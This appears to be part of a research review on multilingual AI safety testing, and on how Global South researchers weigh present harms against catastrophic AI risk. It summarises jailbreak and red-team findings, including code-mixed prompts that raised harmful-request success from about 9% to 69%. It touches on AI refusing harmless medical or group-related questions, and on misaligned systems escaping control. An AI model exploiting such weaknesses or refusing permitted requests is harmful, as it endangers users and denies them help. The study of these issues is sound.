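*HealMed* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of old and new models in medicine, where refusing to answer can itself do harm. It put 400 medical questions to commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, declined 1.5% of them in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, which together made up 14 of its about 16 refusals across all nine languages. GPT-5.4 declined about two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. The gap between languages was small in the older model and has almost disappeared in the newer ones.

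#### When English is the weaker language

Models' safeguards are sometimes weakest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. In 22 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek tested, models gave unsafe answers most often in English. Across all its configurations, Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from earlier research.

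The team checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it hadn't understood the requests. Failures to understand made up 2.2% of its responses, too few to explain the difference. The cause is still unknown, but a company can't assume that a model that passes in English will do equally well or worse in other languages.

Bad translations explain some odd results but few of the gaps between languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in about 11% of the translated prompts they checked. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", so the question was no longer about theft. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in another language. Culture may explain some of the rest. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with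 unusual results.

### MiJaBench: whom does a model protect?

A model's average safety score for a language can hide differences in how well it protects different groups of people. MiJaBench, a test from Brazil's Federal University of Goiás, measures these differences in English and Portuguese. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 43,961 adversarial prompts, each of which tries to get a model to write something hateful about one of 16 groups.

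The team started with two existing collections of hate speech, one in each language, and took 2,000 examples for each group. It didn't translate from English because insults depend on culture. Americans use watermelons in a racial slur, for example, but the reference isn't insulting in Portuguese. A large language model then turned each example into a prompt, using one of 21 settings, such as history or working life, and one of four adversarial framings. The team used the framings equally for all groups, so the framing shouldn't make one group look less protected than another.

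The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine. Only the Portuguese part includes immigrants and elderly people. The team tested 14 models: 12 from the open-weight Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. All of these had successors by late 2026.

Three language models judged every response by majority vote. On a sample that human experts had also labelled, this vote was correct about 91% of the time in English and 90% in Portuguese.

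A single model's refusal rate varied by up to 42% depending on the group attacked. In English, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 31% of attacks on Black people but only 8% of those on people with physical disabilities and 7% on people with mental disabilities. Models also refused attacks on Mexicans much more often than attacks on Chinese people, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia.

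Larger models were not fairer. The smallest Qwen model refused 2% of attacks and so protected all groups about equally poorly. The largest refused 16%, but most of the improvement was for groups that feature heavily in American debates. Size alone did not determine how often a model refused attacks, since a Llama model with one billion parameters refused 36% and GPT-4o mini refused 28%.

#### A comparison from the figures

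Seven groups appear in both languages, counting the two English disability groups as one. The table shows how many percentage points each group's refusal rate was above or below the average in that language.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
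| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The gap between the best- and worst-protected groups was 20.34 points in English (12.29 − (−8.05)) and 8.98 points in Portuguese (4.91 − (−4.07)). For every 2,000 attacks on each group, models refused about 407 more attacks on Black people than on people with disabilities in English, and about 180 more in Portuguese.

The Portuguese gap is less than half as large, but that doesn't make the models safer in Portuguese, since a model that refused nothing would have no gap. The prompts also came from different collections, which may explain some of the difference. Brito and colleagues suspect that models learn sharp American distinctions between groups from English text and apply them less strongly in Portuguese, but haven't tested this. Black people came first and people with disabilities last in both languages, which suggests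 the problem isn't limited to English.

The team also tried to fix the problem by training the one-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer refusals over harmful answers, but left out every prompt about Native Americans. The model's refusal rate for attacks on Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%, so it had apparently learned something general about hateful requests. But the team didn't test harmless requests, so the model may also have begun to refuse reasonable questions about these groups.

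### Low-cost methods for Global South languages

A university team in India or Kenya can rarely afford to retrain a large model. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (February 2026), Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee proposed cheaper ways to make models safer in several languages. Two of the three work at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. Their short paper contains no new experiments and draws on four earlier studies they wrote with colleagues.

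The main method changes a model's attention heads, small components that help determine which earlier words matter for the word the model is processing. Researchers look for the heads that contribute most to harmful answers in a particular language and adjust only those, which changes about 3% of the model's parameters, or 240 million in a model with eight billion.

The adjusted models were safer in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and kept their general ability on tests of knowledge and truthfulness. The paper doesn't report how much money or how many GPU hours the method took. Researchers still have to load the whole model, though one of this size fits on a good gaming graphics card. They also have to find the relevant heads for each language, and India alone has 22 official languages. The method needs an open-weight model, so outsiders can't use it to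 repair a commercial one.

In another of the studies, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English but about 69% of the time in code-mixed versions, and over 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The researchers found that in the code-mixed versions, the models paid less attention to the words that signalled harm, such as "violence", and more to harmless parts of the sentence. Their correction, which detects this shift and restores attention to the important words, recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Applied to the average figures, that would reduce the success rate from 69% to about 21%, still more than twice the rate in English.

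The third study asked people from different cultures to judge models' answers, then trained models on their preferences. The training substantially reduced answers that local people found insensitive, including some that ordinary tests for toxic language had missed. The fourth found that correcting a model's factual error in English often did not correct it in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer who fixes a dangerous medical error in English should therefore check the Tamil answer too.

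AfriGuard offers newer evidence that small models can improve. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Further training also raised another small model's score from 75.5 to 86.8 on a test of telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages. But the training needed a carefully checked dataset, with three paid native speakers for each language. For many languages, finding and paying these speakers may be harder than getting access to a GPU.

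### What a literal translation misses

A model can translate every word correctly and still miss an emergency. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, her home country, at the Delhi launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch, she asked the audience to imagine a woman writing to a pregnancy advice service that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. Her words translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water".

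A system that learned its warning signs in English could mistake a Malawian woman's description of being in labour for a remark about housework. Sibande gave this as a hypothetical example. Refusal rates measure only part of safety and would miss this error, because the woman asks for nothing harmful. A test would need someone who knows how women in Malawi describe labour to catch it.

At the same launch, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub said that people in Nairobi speak Swahili very differently from people in Mombasa. So a model could do well on a standard Swahili test and still misunderstand many Kenyans.

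Researchers in several regions now build tests from local material instead of translating English ones. *SESGO* (2025) uses popular Latin American sayings to check whether models repeat stereotypes about race, class, gender and national origin in Spanish. It found that methods developed to reduce bias in English didn't transfer well to Spanish. Hackathon projects, such as the one in Mexico, have also focused on regional slang.

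A health test translated from English might leave out questions that many Indian patients would ask. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. They also report that in India's Samiksha project, developers learned from community health workers how people look for medical information, what terms they use and how long they want answers to be.

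Tests like these are hard to expand. At the Delhi launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, which worked on Samiksha, said the company would like to do the same for thousands of languages but needs a way to repeat the tests regularly. AI judges could help, but they aren't equally reliable in every language. The Frontier Model Forum describes joint tests, led by Singapore with Kenya taking part, that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The AI judges disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

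### The New Delhi commitments

The Indian government announced two voluntary commitments by AI companies at the AI summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

The first commitment is to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on work. The second is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that companies will evaluate "multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages", and can choose which tools, benchmarks and AI systems to use. They will also work with local organisations on tests for under-represented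 languages.

The commitments leave companies a lot of freedom. A company could test its model in Hindi and Spanish, ignore Hausa, and still say it had tested a subset of languages. It could also test "capabilities" by checking whether the model answers questions well, without checking whether it declines harmful ones. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitments but warned that they could become a box-ticking exercise. They want independent testers to be able to check models, and companies to publish the detailed results of their own tests.

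Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported mixed reactions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considered any commitments at all a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that loss of control, child safety and national security had dominated private conversations at the summit but were missing from its official results.

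Follow-up has been modest so far. In July the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its advice on testing for weapons and cyber risks in different languages. It suggested full tests for priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum standard of safety for languages with little data. It also warned that each language needs testers who are fluent in it and expert in the risk, and that such people are scarce. The Delhi network planned multilingual benchmarks in response to the commitments but has announced no results.

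No signatory appears to have published a report on how it is meeting the language commitment. Companies have until the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, to publish their usage statistics, but ThePrint mentions no deadline for the language tests.

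## Do researchers in the Global South have different priorities?

Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers in the Global South and those in the main hubs worry about different AI risks. In print, some Global South researchers argue that safety work should concentrate on harm from deployed AI, while others argue that poorer countries have special reasons to fear highly capable AI. Work on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence, might connect the two concerns.

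### Harms that model tests miss

Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), written after the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, she distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how an institution uses a system and from the society where it does so.

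Her examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, an automated welfare system with no right of appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause such harm in another country because the institutions there are different.

Orembo also argues that safety rules are written as if a "safe background" already exists. For example, a law that makes companies publish their models' faults may change nothing where courts, regulators and newspapers are too weak for anyone to use that information to sue, fine or embarrass a company. She wants the African Union to run a regional institute that gathers its own evidence, with help from civil society groups.

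She agrees that model risks deserve serious attention, but objects mainly to how little anyone measures other risks. She cites a preliminary report by a UN scientific panel, which found that AI is least predictable in places with few resources and described translation systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Model risks and deployment risks can overlap, as they do in her complaint. Testing the model in the right language could find the translation error, but no laboratory test would reveal that a welfare ministry has no appeals procedure.

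In December 2025, Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on digital safety, argued that engineers who try to align AI with human values tend to assume that users resemble the people who built the system. It wants researchers to classify risks according to the languages, cultures and histories of the places where people use AI.

### Why poorer countries might fear highly capable AI

Orembo's examples don't require major advances in AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discussed future systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected such systems within five to ten years. Three of the five had worked with ILINA, the Nairobi research programme.

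They argue that highly capable AI could make many existing problems worse, and they describe six risks. They don't ask governments to set aside poverty or war to think about AI.

| Risk | Existing weakness | What highly capable AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Dependence on cheap labour | Companies in rich countries automate work they used to send abroad |
| Armed conflict | Frequent wars | More groups obtain autonomous weapons, or help with designing biological ones |
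| Authoritarian rule | Weak courts and regulators | Rulers can watch and attack opponents without relying on people who might refuse orders |
| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Systems that know a user's personal details become more persuasive |
| Cultural subordination | Little influence over how companies train models | Widely used systems spread Western norms |
| Mass death | None needed | Systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival |

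Mass death is the exception in this list because a misaligned system could kill people anywhere. The authors add that these deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that had neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They also argue that human extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, though they cite only one example, from southern Africa. This argument could make longtermism sound less foreign than it did to the people Brazilian organisers tried to persuade before 2022.

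Their case is stronger for some risks than for others. On armed conflict, they cite a count of about 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020. They argue that armed groups there could come to use advanced AI even if those groups lack the skills and computing power now. Foreign governments already supply weapons to factions in Sudan and elsewhere, smugglers could supply others, and prices may fall as they did for drones.

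The argument about manipulation is less direct. Surveys have found that people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do. Other studies link education to resisting false information. Neither result shows that an AI system would manipulate people more easily in poorer countries than in richer ones, and people who trust a tool because it has been useful aren't necessarily gullible.

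Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws could protect people enough, since people could reach a banned foreign system through a virtual private network. They want governments in the Global South to try to influence how companies develop highly capable AI before it arrives. They also recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically, because they think general concern about AI won't be enough.

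Like Orembo, they start their argument from the weakness of institutions. But while she concludes that researchers should study what current systems do in African countries, they want African governments to pay attention to systems that don't yet exist. A regional institute could do both, but a small one would have to decide which to do first.

### Gradual disempowerment as common ground

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover. They write that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. If cheaper machines can take their place, institutions lose a reason to look after people.

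Making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this. A company could replace its staff with perfectly obedient systems, and its competitors might then have to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process, which could become permanent and even end in extinction.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the Global South. In its bleakest scenario, AI removes the economic need for large populations, so rich countries bypass much of the Global South instead of exploiting it. They still want its land and minerals, but need few local people to extract them. In a milder scenario, informal businesses survive but lose their connection to the AI systems that handle credit, insurance and government. In a hopeful one, AI helps poorer countries get past old obstacles to development.

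The milder scenario resembles Orembo's example of credit scoring. A lender wrongly refusing one market trader is a deployment harm. If lenders, insurers and ministries all exclude informal workers, and the economy no longer needs those workers' labour, they have little power to demand better treatment. Abungu and colleagues' account of authoritarian rule is similar, since a ruler with automated police no longer depends on officers' consent.

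But the common ground is limited. A right of appeal would help the trader get her loan, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs. Some governments already depend little on their citizens because they live on oil or mineral revenue, and AI could make that problem worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another weakness, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

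### The African agenda for AI safety

The agenda that Segun and colleagues published in August 2025 is the most detailed joint statement of African priorities. Most of its 25 authors worked at African institutions, including four at a university in Kumasi, Ghana. At least five worked in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg, including one at the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian government funder.

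They define AI safety as a field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI. For their own purposes, they concentrate on significant threats to the security of people and the environment. They borrow three categories of risk from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*:

- **Malicious use.** OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana have used deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile money scams.
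- **Malfunction.** A diagnostic tool may stop working during a power cut, or a model trained mainly on American and European data may give bad advice in an African clinic.
- **Systemic risks.** Chatbots may replace call centre workers, data centres may compete with farmers for water, and discarded hardware may add to electronic waste.

The paper describes catastrophic risks as "remote", meaning long-term, and says little about how a catastrophe might happen. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text below it is about drones, arms trafficking and terrorist groups. It warns that terrorist groups could hijack military AI, not that AI systems could escape human control.

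The agenda's figure of 26.8% is the share of African states in the Global Index on Responsible AI with concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability (11 of 41). A state counted if researchers found evidence of government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state groups, so a university project could qualify a state whose government had done nothing. Kenya was the only state with evidence of all three.

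Data collection ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The figure therefore excludes nearly everything African governments have done since AI safety summits began, including South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework. It is also a poor measure of policy on catastrophic risk, because it could include a policy on the accuracy of ordinary software.

Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

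- Governments should base AI rules on human rights and involve the communities that AI affects.
- An African AI Safety Institute should test local models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, online courses and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its dangers.
- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and organised disinformation, using benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
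- The African Union should hold an annual forum for at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on AI safety and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries.

Only the institute's work on frontier models has a clear link to catastrophic risk. Yet Cecil Abungu signed both this agenda and the 2024 paper that warns of mass death. He may see rights, disinformation and extinction as parts of one problem, although a paper with 25 authors is bound to involve compromise.

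### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

Some critics object to any emphasis on catastrophe because they think it distracts from people AI already harms. The complaint is common in the main hubs too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the argument to the Global South. It doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it objects to ranking it first when people there are already suffering.

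#### Public concern and research

Experiments on public opinion give little support to the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about existential threats, others read headlines about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

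The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about current harms. In the second of three experiments, people who had read them rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants cared more about current harms than about catastrophe throughout, at least when they judged what AI could do and was likely to do.

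The participants answered right after reading a few headlines, and none of them were in the Global South. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Conference papers give some evidence of what researchers focus on. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro, of the New York institute Data & Society, to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, using language models to sort them by title and abstract. They counted work on alignment, interpretability, misuse and loss of control as safety, and most work on harm to people and groups as ethics.

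The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had been less popular, but the counts can't show that.

Catastrophic risk was also a rare subject. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or training models to behave as intended. Some of that research was no doubt motivated by worry about catastrophe, but it can also help with ordinary faults.

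Silva and Oduro mainly criticize safety research for leaving people out. No safety abstract named Black or African-diaspora communities, and only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. They acknowledge that their definitions put most research on bias under ethics, so they also recorded the words each abstract used and where each paper appeared, and those checks supported the same conclusion.

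Their figures also partly support Orembo. Only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, but only 4.8% of ethics papers did, and just 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. More ethics research of the usual kind would not necessarily help her understand how a welfare system works in Kenya.

#### Policy and money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little evidence in policy that attention to existential risk distracts from current problems. It notes that California passed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems during the debate about existential risk. But California has a large government that can work on several problems at once. Distraction is more plausible in a small country, where a ministry might have only two AI specialists to cover every meeting.

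Evidence from international policy is mixed. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on emerging risks, the kind of narrowing that critics fear. At the Delhi summit that February, by contrast, one campaigner complained that the official results had left out loss of control. India's 13 official safety projects also deal mostly with bias, deepfakes and other current problems.

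It is unclear whether donors have moved money from present harms to catastrophic risk, because that depends on what each would otherwise have funded. In the Global South, much of the money comes from separate budgets. Canada and Britain pay for the African Hub on AI Safety from development funds, and Coefficient Giving's call for research on AI and poverty excludes catastrophic risk, which another of its funds covers. Separate budgets reduce direct competition between the two causes, but a donor can still increase one budget by cutting the other.

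The popularity of AI safety may have helped research on present harms. The African Hub, which has "AI safety" in its name, studies gender-based violence and disinformation. Its funders might have paid for that work under another name, but the AI safety label evidently didn't prevent it.

### What surveys of researchers show

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk.

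That figure depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. Alignment and control formed a separate category, at 4.0%, and disempowerment another, at 1.0%. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Few researchers put bias first either (4.5%).

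Someone who named misinformation as their greatest worry might also consider extinction an urgent problem, so the survey doesn't show people's full priorities. It also took place more than two years ago, and AI has advanced so much since then that the answers could well be different now.

About 17% of respondents, or 714 people, worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report this group's worries separately. 60% of the group worked in China or India, which leaves only about 286 people in the other 45 countries. If 3.4% of those 286 had named existential risk, that would be about ten people, so even separate results could reveal only a very large regional difference. The survey was also only in English.

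The comparisons the team does report show why a regional figure would be hard to interpret. About 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A gap between Brazil and Britain could therefore come from different expectations about AGI or different proportions of men and women.

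### What people choose to work on

Research topics might reveal priorities better than a survey, because people spend months on them. Four of the six governance topics that ILINA suggested for its 2025 fellows mentioned existential risk, catastrophic risk or large-scale biological attacks. One was how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, and another was how those governments could influence the development of AI.

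The list for the fifth cohort has a different emphasis and no longer includes the word "existential". The ILINA Program suggests, for example, that fellows study how countries in the Global South should adapt European AI law, or how to protect whistleblowers when experts disagree about a danger. Its suggested tests of misuse cover biological and chemical hazards, but also surveillance, censorship and healthcare.

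One topic, close to a compromise between Orembo and Abungu, would have fellows look for harms specific to the Global South that would not occur without frontier AI. It would probably exclude a simple credit-scoring program, but might include a scam in which AI agents impersonate thousands of people's relatives in their own languages.

ILINA may have changed its priorities, though it still advertised the 2026 fellowship as work on global catastrophic risks. Or it may have found that more practical questions suit junior researchers better. Either way, the lists show what the organisers wanted to supervise, and applicants had good reason to propose something similar.

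Hackathon projects came from a wider range of people. Of six projects from Bogotá and Mexico in the June 2026 hackathon, most, such as the dataset of drone attacks and the benchmark on regional slang, had a strong local element. None was directly about AI escaping human control. *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, a report from another hackathon, is about exploitation and the power to govern AI.

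The six projects are weak evidence that Latin Americans prefer local problems when they have a free choice. They are six of the 216 that teams submitted, and most of them are known because they won a prize or a mention. In Buenos Aires, Luca De Leo and his colleagues had used two hackathons in 2025 to study a moratorium on superintelligent AI and tests for weapons of mass destruction. The theme of an event probably has a large effect on what people do there.

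### Separating location from everything else

Funders and programmes choose people partly by topic. Open Philanthropy supported Abungu's fellowship because it dealt with longtermism, and the African Hub recruits students to map the harms of AI. Anyone comparing the two groups would find very different priorities, although both work in Africa, mostly because of how the funders chose people.

A Brookings webinar in February 2025 shows how closely people's opinions on AI safety can follow their employers' aims. Its speakers represented different regions, but they also worked for organisations with different aims. Grace Chege of ILINA defined safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that frontier AI could help the criminal networks that run scam centres in Myanmar and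 Cambodia. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety and mainly debated bias, privacy and transparency.

Programmes don't fully determine what people think. *Whose Safety?* severely criticises the AI safety field, even though Silva did most of the work for it during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety and Ethics. But a researcher who wants another fellowship may hesitate to be so blunt.

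The main hubs also contain every side of the argument. *Nature* published the complaint about doomsday talk from London, where many people who worry about doomsday are also based. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who works in Tunis, criticised two well-known American predictions that superintelligent AI would soon destroy humanity or make it obsolete. His article examines the steps from an explosion in machine intelligence to lethal misalignment, as an American sceptic might, so his location doesn't make it a Tunisian view.

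A comparison by location can mislead if the samples have different mixes of professions. Suppose that 80% of computer scientists and 20% of lawyers put loss of control first, in both London and Nairobi. In a London sample of 75 computer scientists and 25 lawyers, 65% would put it first. In a Nairobi sample of 25 computer scientists and 75 lawyers, 35% would. The 30-percentage-point difference would look like a regional disagreement, although location had no effect.

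A useful survey of researchers' priorities would record each person's discipline, employer and funding sources, and where they live and grew up. It could then compare a university computer scientist in Nairobi with one in London, neither paid by an AI safety funder. It would have to recruit people outside AI safety programmes, offer questions in languages other than English, and include enough people from each region to compare regions. It should also ask what they would study if they could choose any topic and still be paid. No published survey appears to have done this.

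## Can work done in the Global South reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

Work done in the Global South could reduce catastrophic risk from AI in several ways, but there is little public evidence that it has. In 2023, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, then all at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, made what is still the most detailed case that it could, challenging the assumption that countries without leading AI companies are bystanders. Later events support parts of their argument, but companies and governments in the United States and China still make many of the most important decisions.

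### Four ways to matter

Abungu and colleagues asked how countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether anyone builds AI capable of causing a global catastrophe. They made four conditional claims and suggested what governments could do.

| Claim | Condition | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| These countries may host the computers that train highly capable AI | They build powerful supercomputers, or companies train models in data centres there | Require reports of large training runs, inspect data centres, check who rents the computers |
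| Their workers supply human feedback for training | Human feedback stays important, and companies keep buying it there | Raise pay and taxes in the data-labelling industry |
| Their developers may modify powerful open-weight models | Companies keep releasing such models | Require risk assessments, and approval before the riskiest releases |
| Their governments can shape international rules | International agreements become a main way to make AI safe | Join negotiations early, and learn about AI's risks as well as its benefits |

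#### Data centres

In 2023, Abungu and colleagues used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts of power to train the most capable models. According to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), Malaysia now has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That averages about 200 megawatts each, but operators may reserve electricity long before they use it, and training the best models now takes far more than 10 megawatts.

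Chinese companies had come to rely on rented computers overseas, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). It is unclear how much of this capacity they used to train models rather than run them, but the region's data centres had become important enough for the United States to restrict them.

The new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing on advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the final user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

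Malaysia quickly went along with this and said its data centres must comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, so the government had a lot to lose. When the United States blacklisted seven firms in the region on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or serve them. The prospect of controls had already frightened lenders. In Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026), bankers estimated that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

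The first claim therefore looks half right. A host government can stop a data centre from serving a particular customer, but here the United States decided which customers to exclude, to keep chips from China. Abungu and colleagues had expected American regulation to be the main control on American companies, and had suggested that host countries cooperate with it. They were less accurate in thinking that countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the best chips. Malaysia and Brazil now need American approval for many purchases, although a licence is not a ban and India isn't one of the five countries.

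The new rule could still help with safety. To comply, operators have to find out who their customers are and how much computing each customer uses, and a government could use much the same records to spot a large training run.

#### Human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the first. Some people who do this kind of work live in the Global South. OpenAI, for example, hired a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India to label harmful text, and the firm reportedly paid its Kenyan workers $13 to $16 a day.

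Abungu and colleagues reasoned that higher wages and taxes would make this training more expensive, and so make highly capable AI harder to build. But developers also use human feedback to make models safer. A company facing higher costs might use less of it, or move the work to another country, and keep building more capable models. Abungu and colleagues assumed that companies wouldn't want to release badly misaligned models, and acknowledged that the richest companies might just pay the higher costs.

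Training also relies less on data labellers than it used to, because developers now make more use of feedback from other AI models and of tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Better pay for labellers may well be worthwhile for their own sake, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

#### Open-weight models

The condition for the third claim still holds, since companies continue to release open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Modifying them takes little hardware. Abungu and colleagues cite a method that cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single GPU.

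However, this gives the Global South no special role, because someone in Toronto can modify the same model just as easily. The original developer decides whether to release a model with dangerous abilities, and no government can recall it once people have downloaded it. Licensing rules in India might catch a careless company there but would probably miss a criminal. Abungu and colleagues accept that their proposals need efficient regulators and point to tax collection in India and Singapore as evidence that those countries can regulate efficiently.

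Poorer countries may still be the first to suffer from a carelessly released model. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* raises the possibility that a company will release a model without thinking about conflict zones, and that insurgents there will use it. This gives researchers in those countries a good reason to study what modified models can do, but stopping the release would depend on the developer or its government.

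#### International rules

Abungu and colleagues support the fourth claim with two historical examples. In 2001, African countries and their allies pushed the World Trade Organization to discuss how drug patents affected access to medicines. That November, its members confirmed that governments could let other firms make patented drugs without the patent owner's consent. In 2015, India insisted that rich countries take on stricter duties under the Paris climate agreement, and the final text reflected this.

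These countries had something to bargain with. India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter, so a climate agreement without it would have been much weaker. Few governments in the Global South have anything comparable in AI, though data centres might give Malaysia some influence.

The two victories also gave poorer countries more freedom, while preventing a catastrophe might require stricter rules for everyone. Abungu and colleagues warned that if governments come to believe highly capable AI is essential for development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own.

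The meetings of 2026 are an early test. The two commitments companies made at the Delhi summit in February were voluntary, and neither dealt with loss of control. At the United Nations' Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries agree on how to test AI and assign responsibility, safety will spread with the technology. Orembo objected that this assumed countries already agreed on what safety is.

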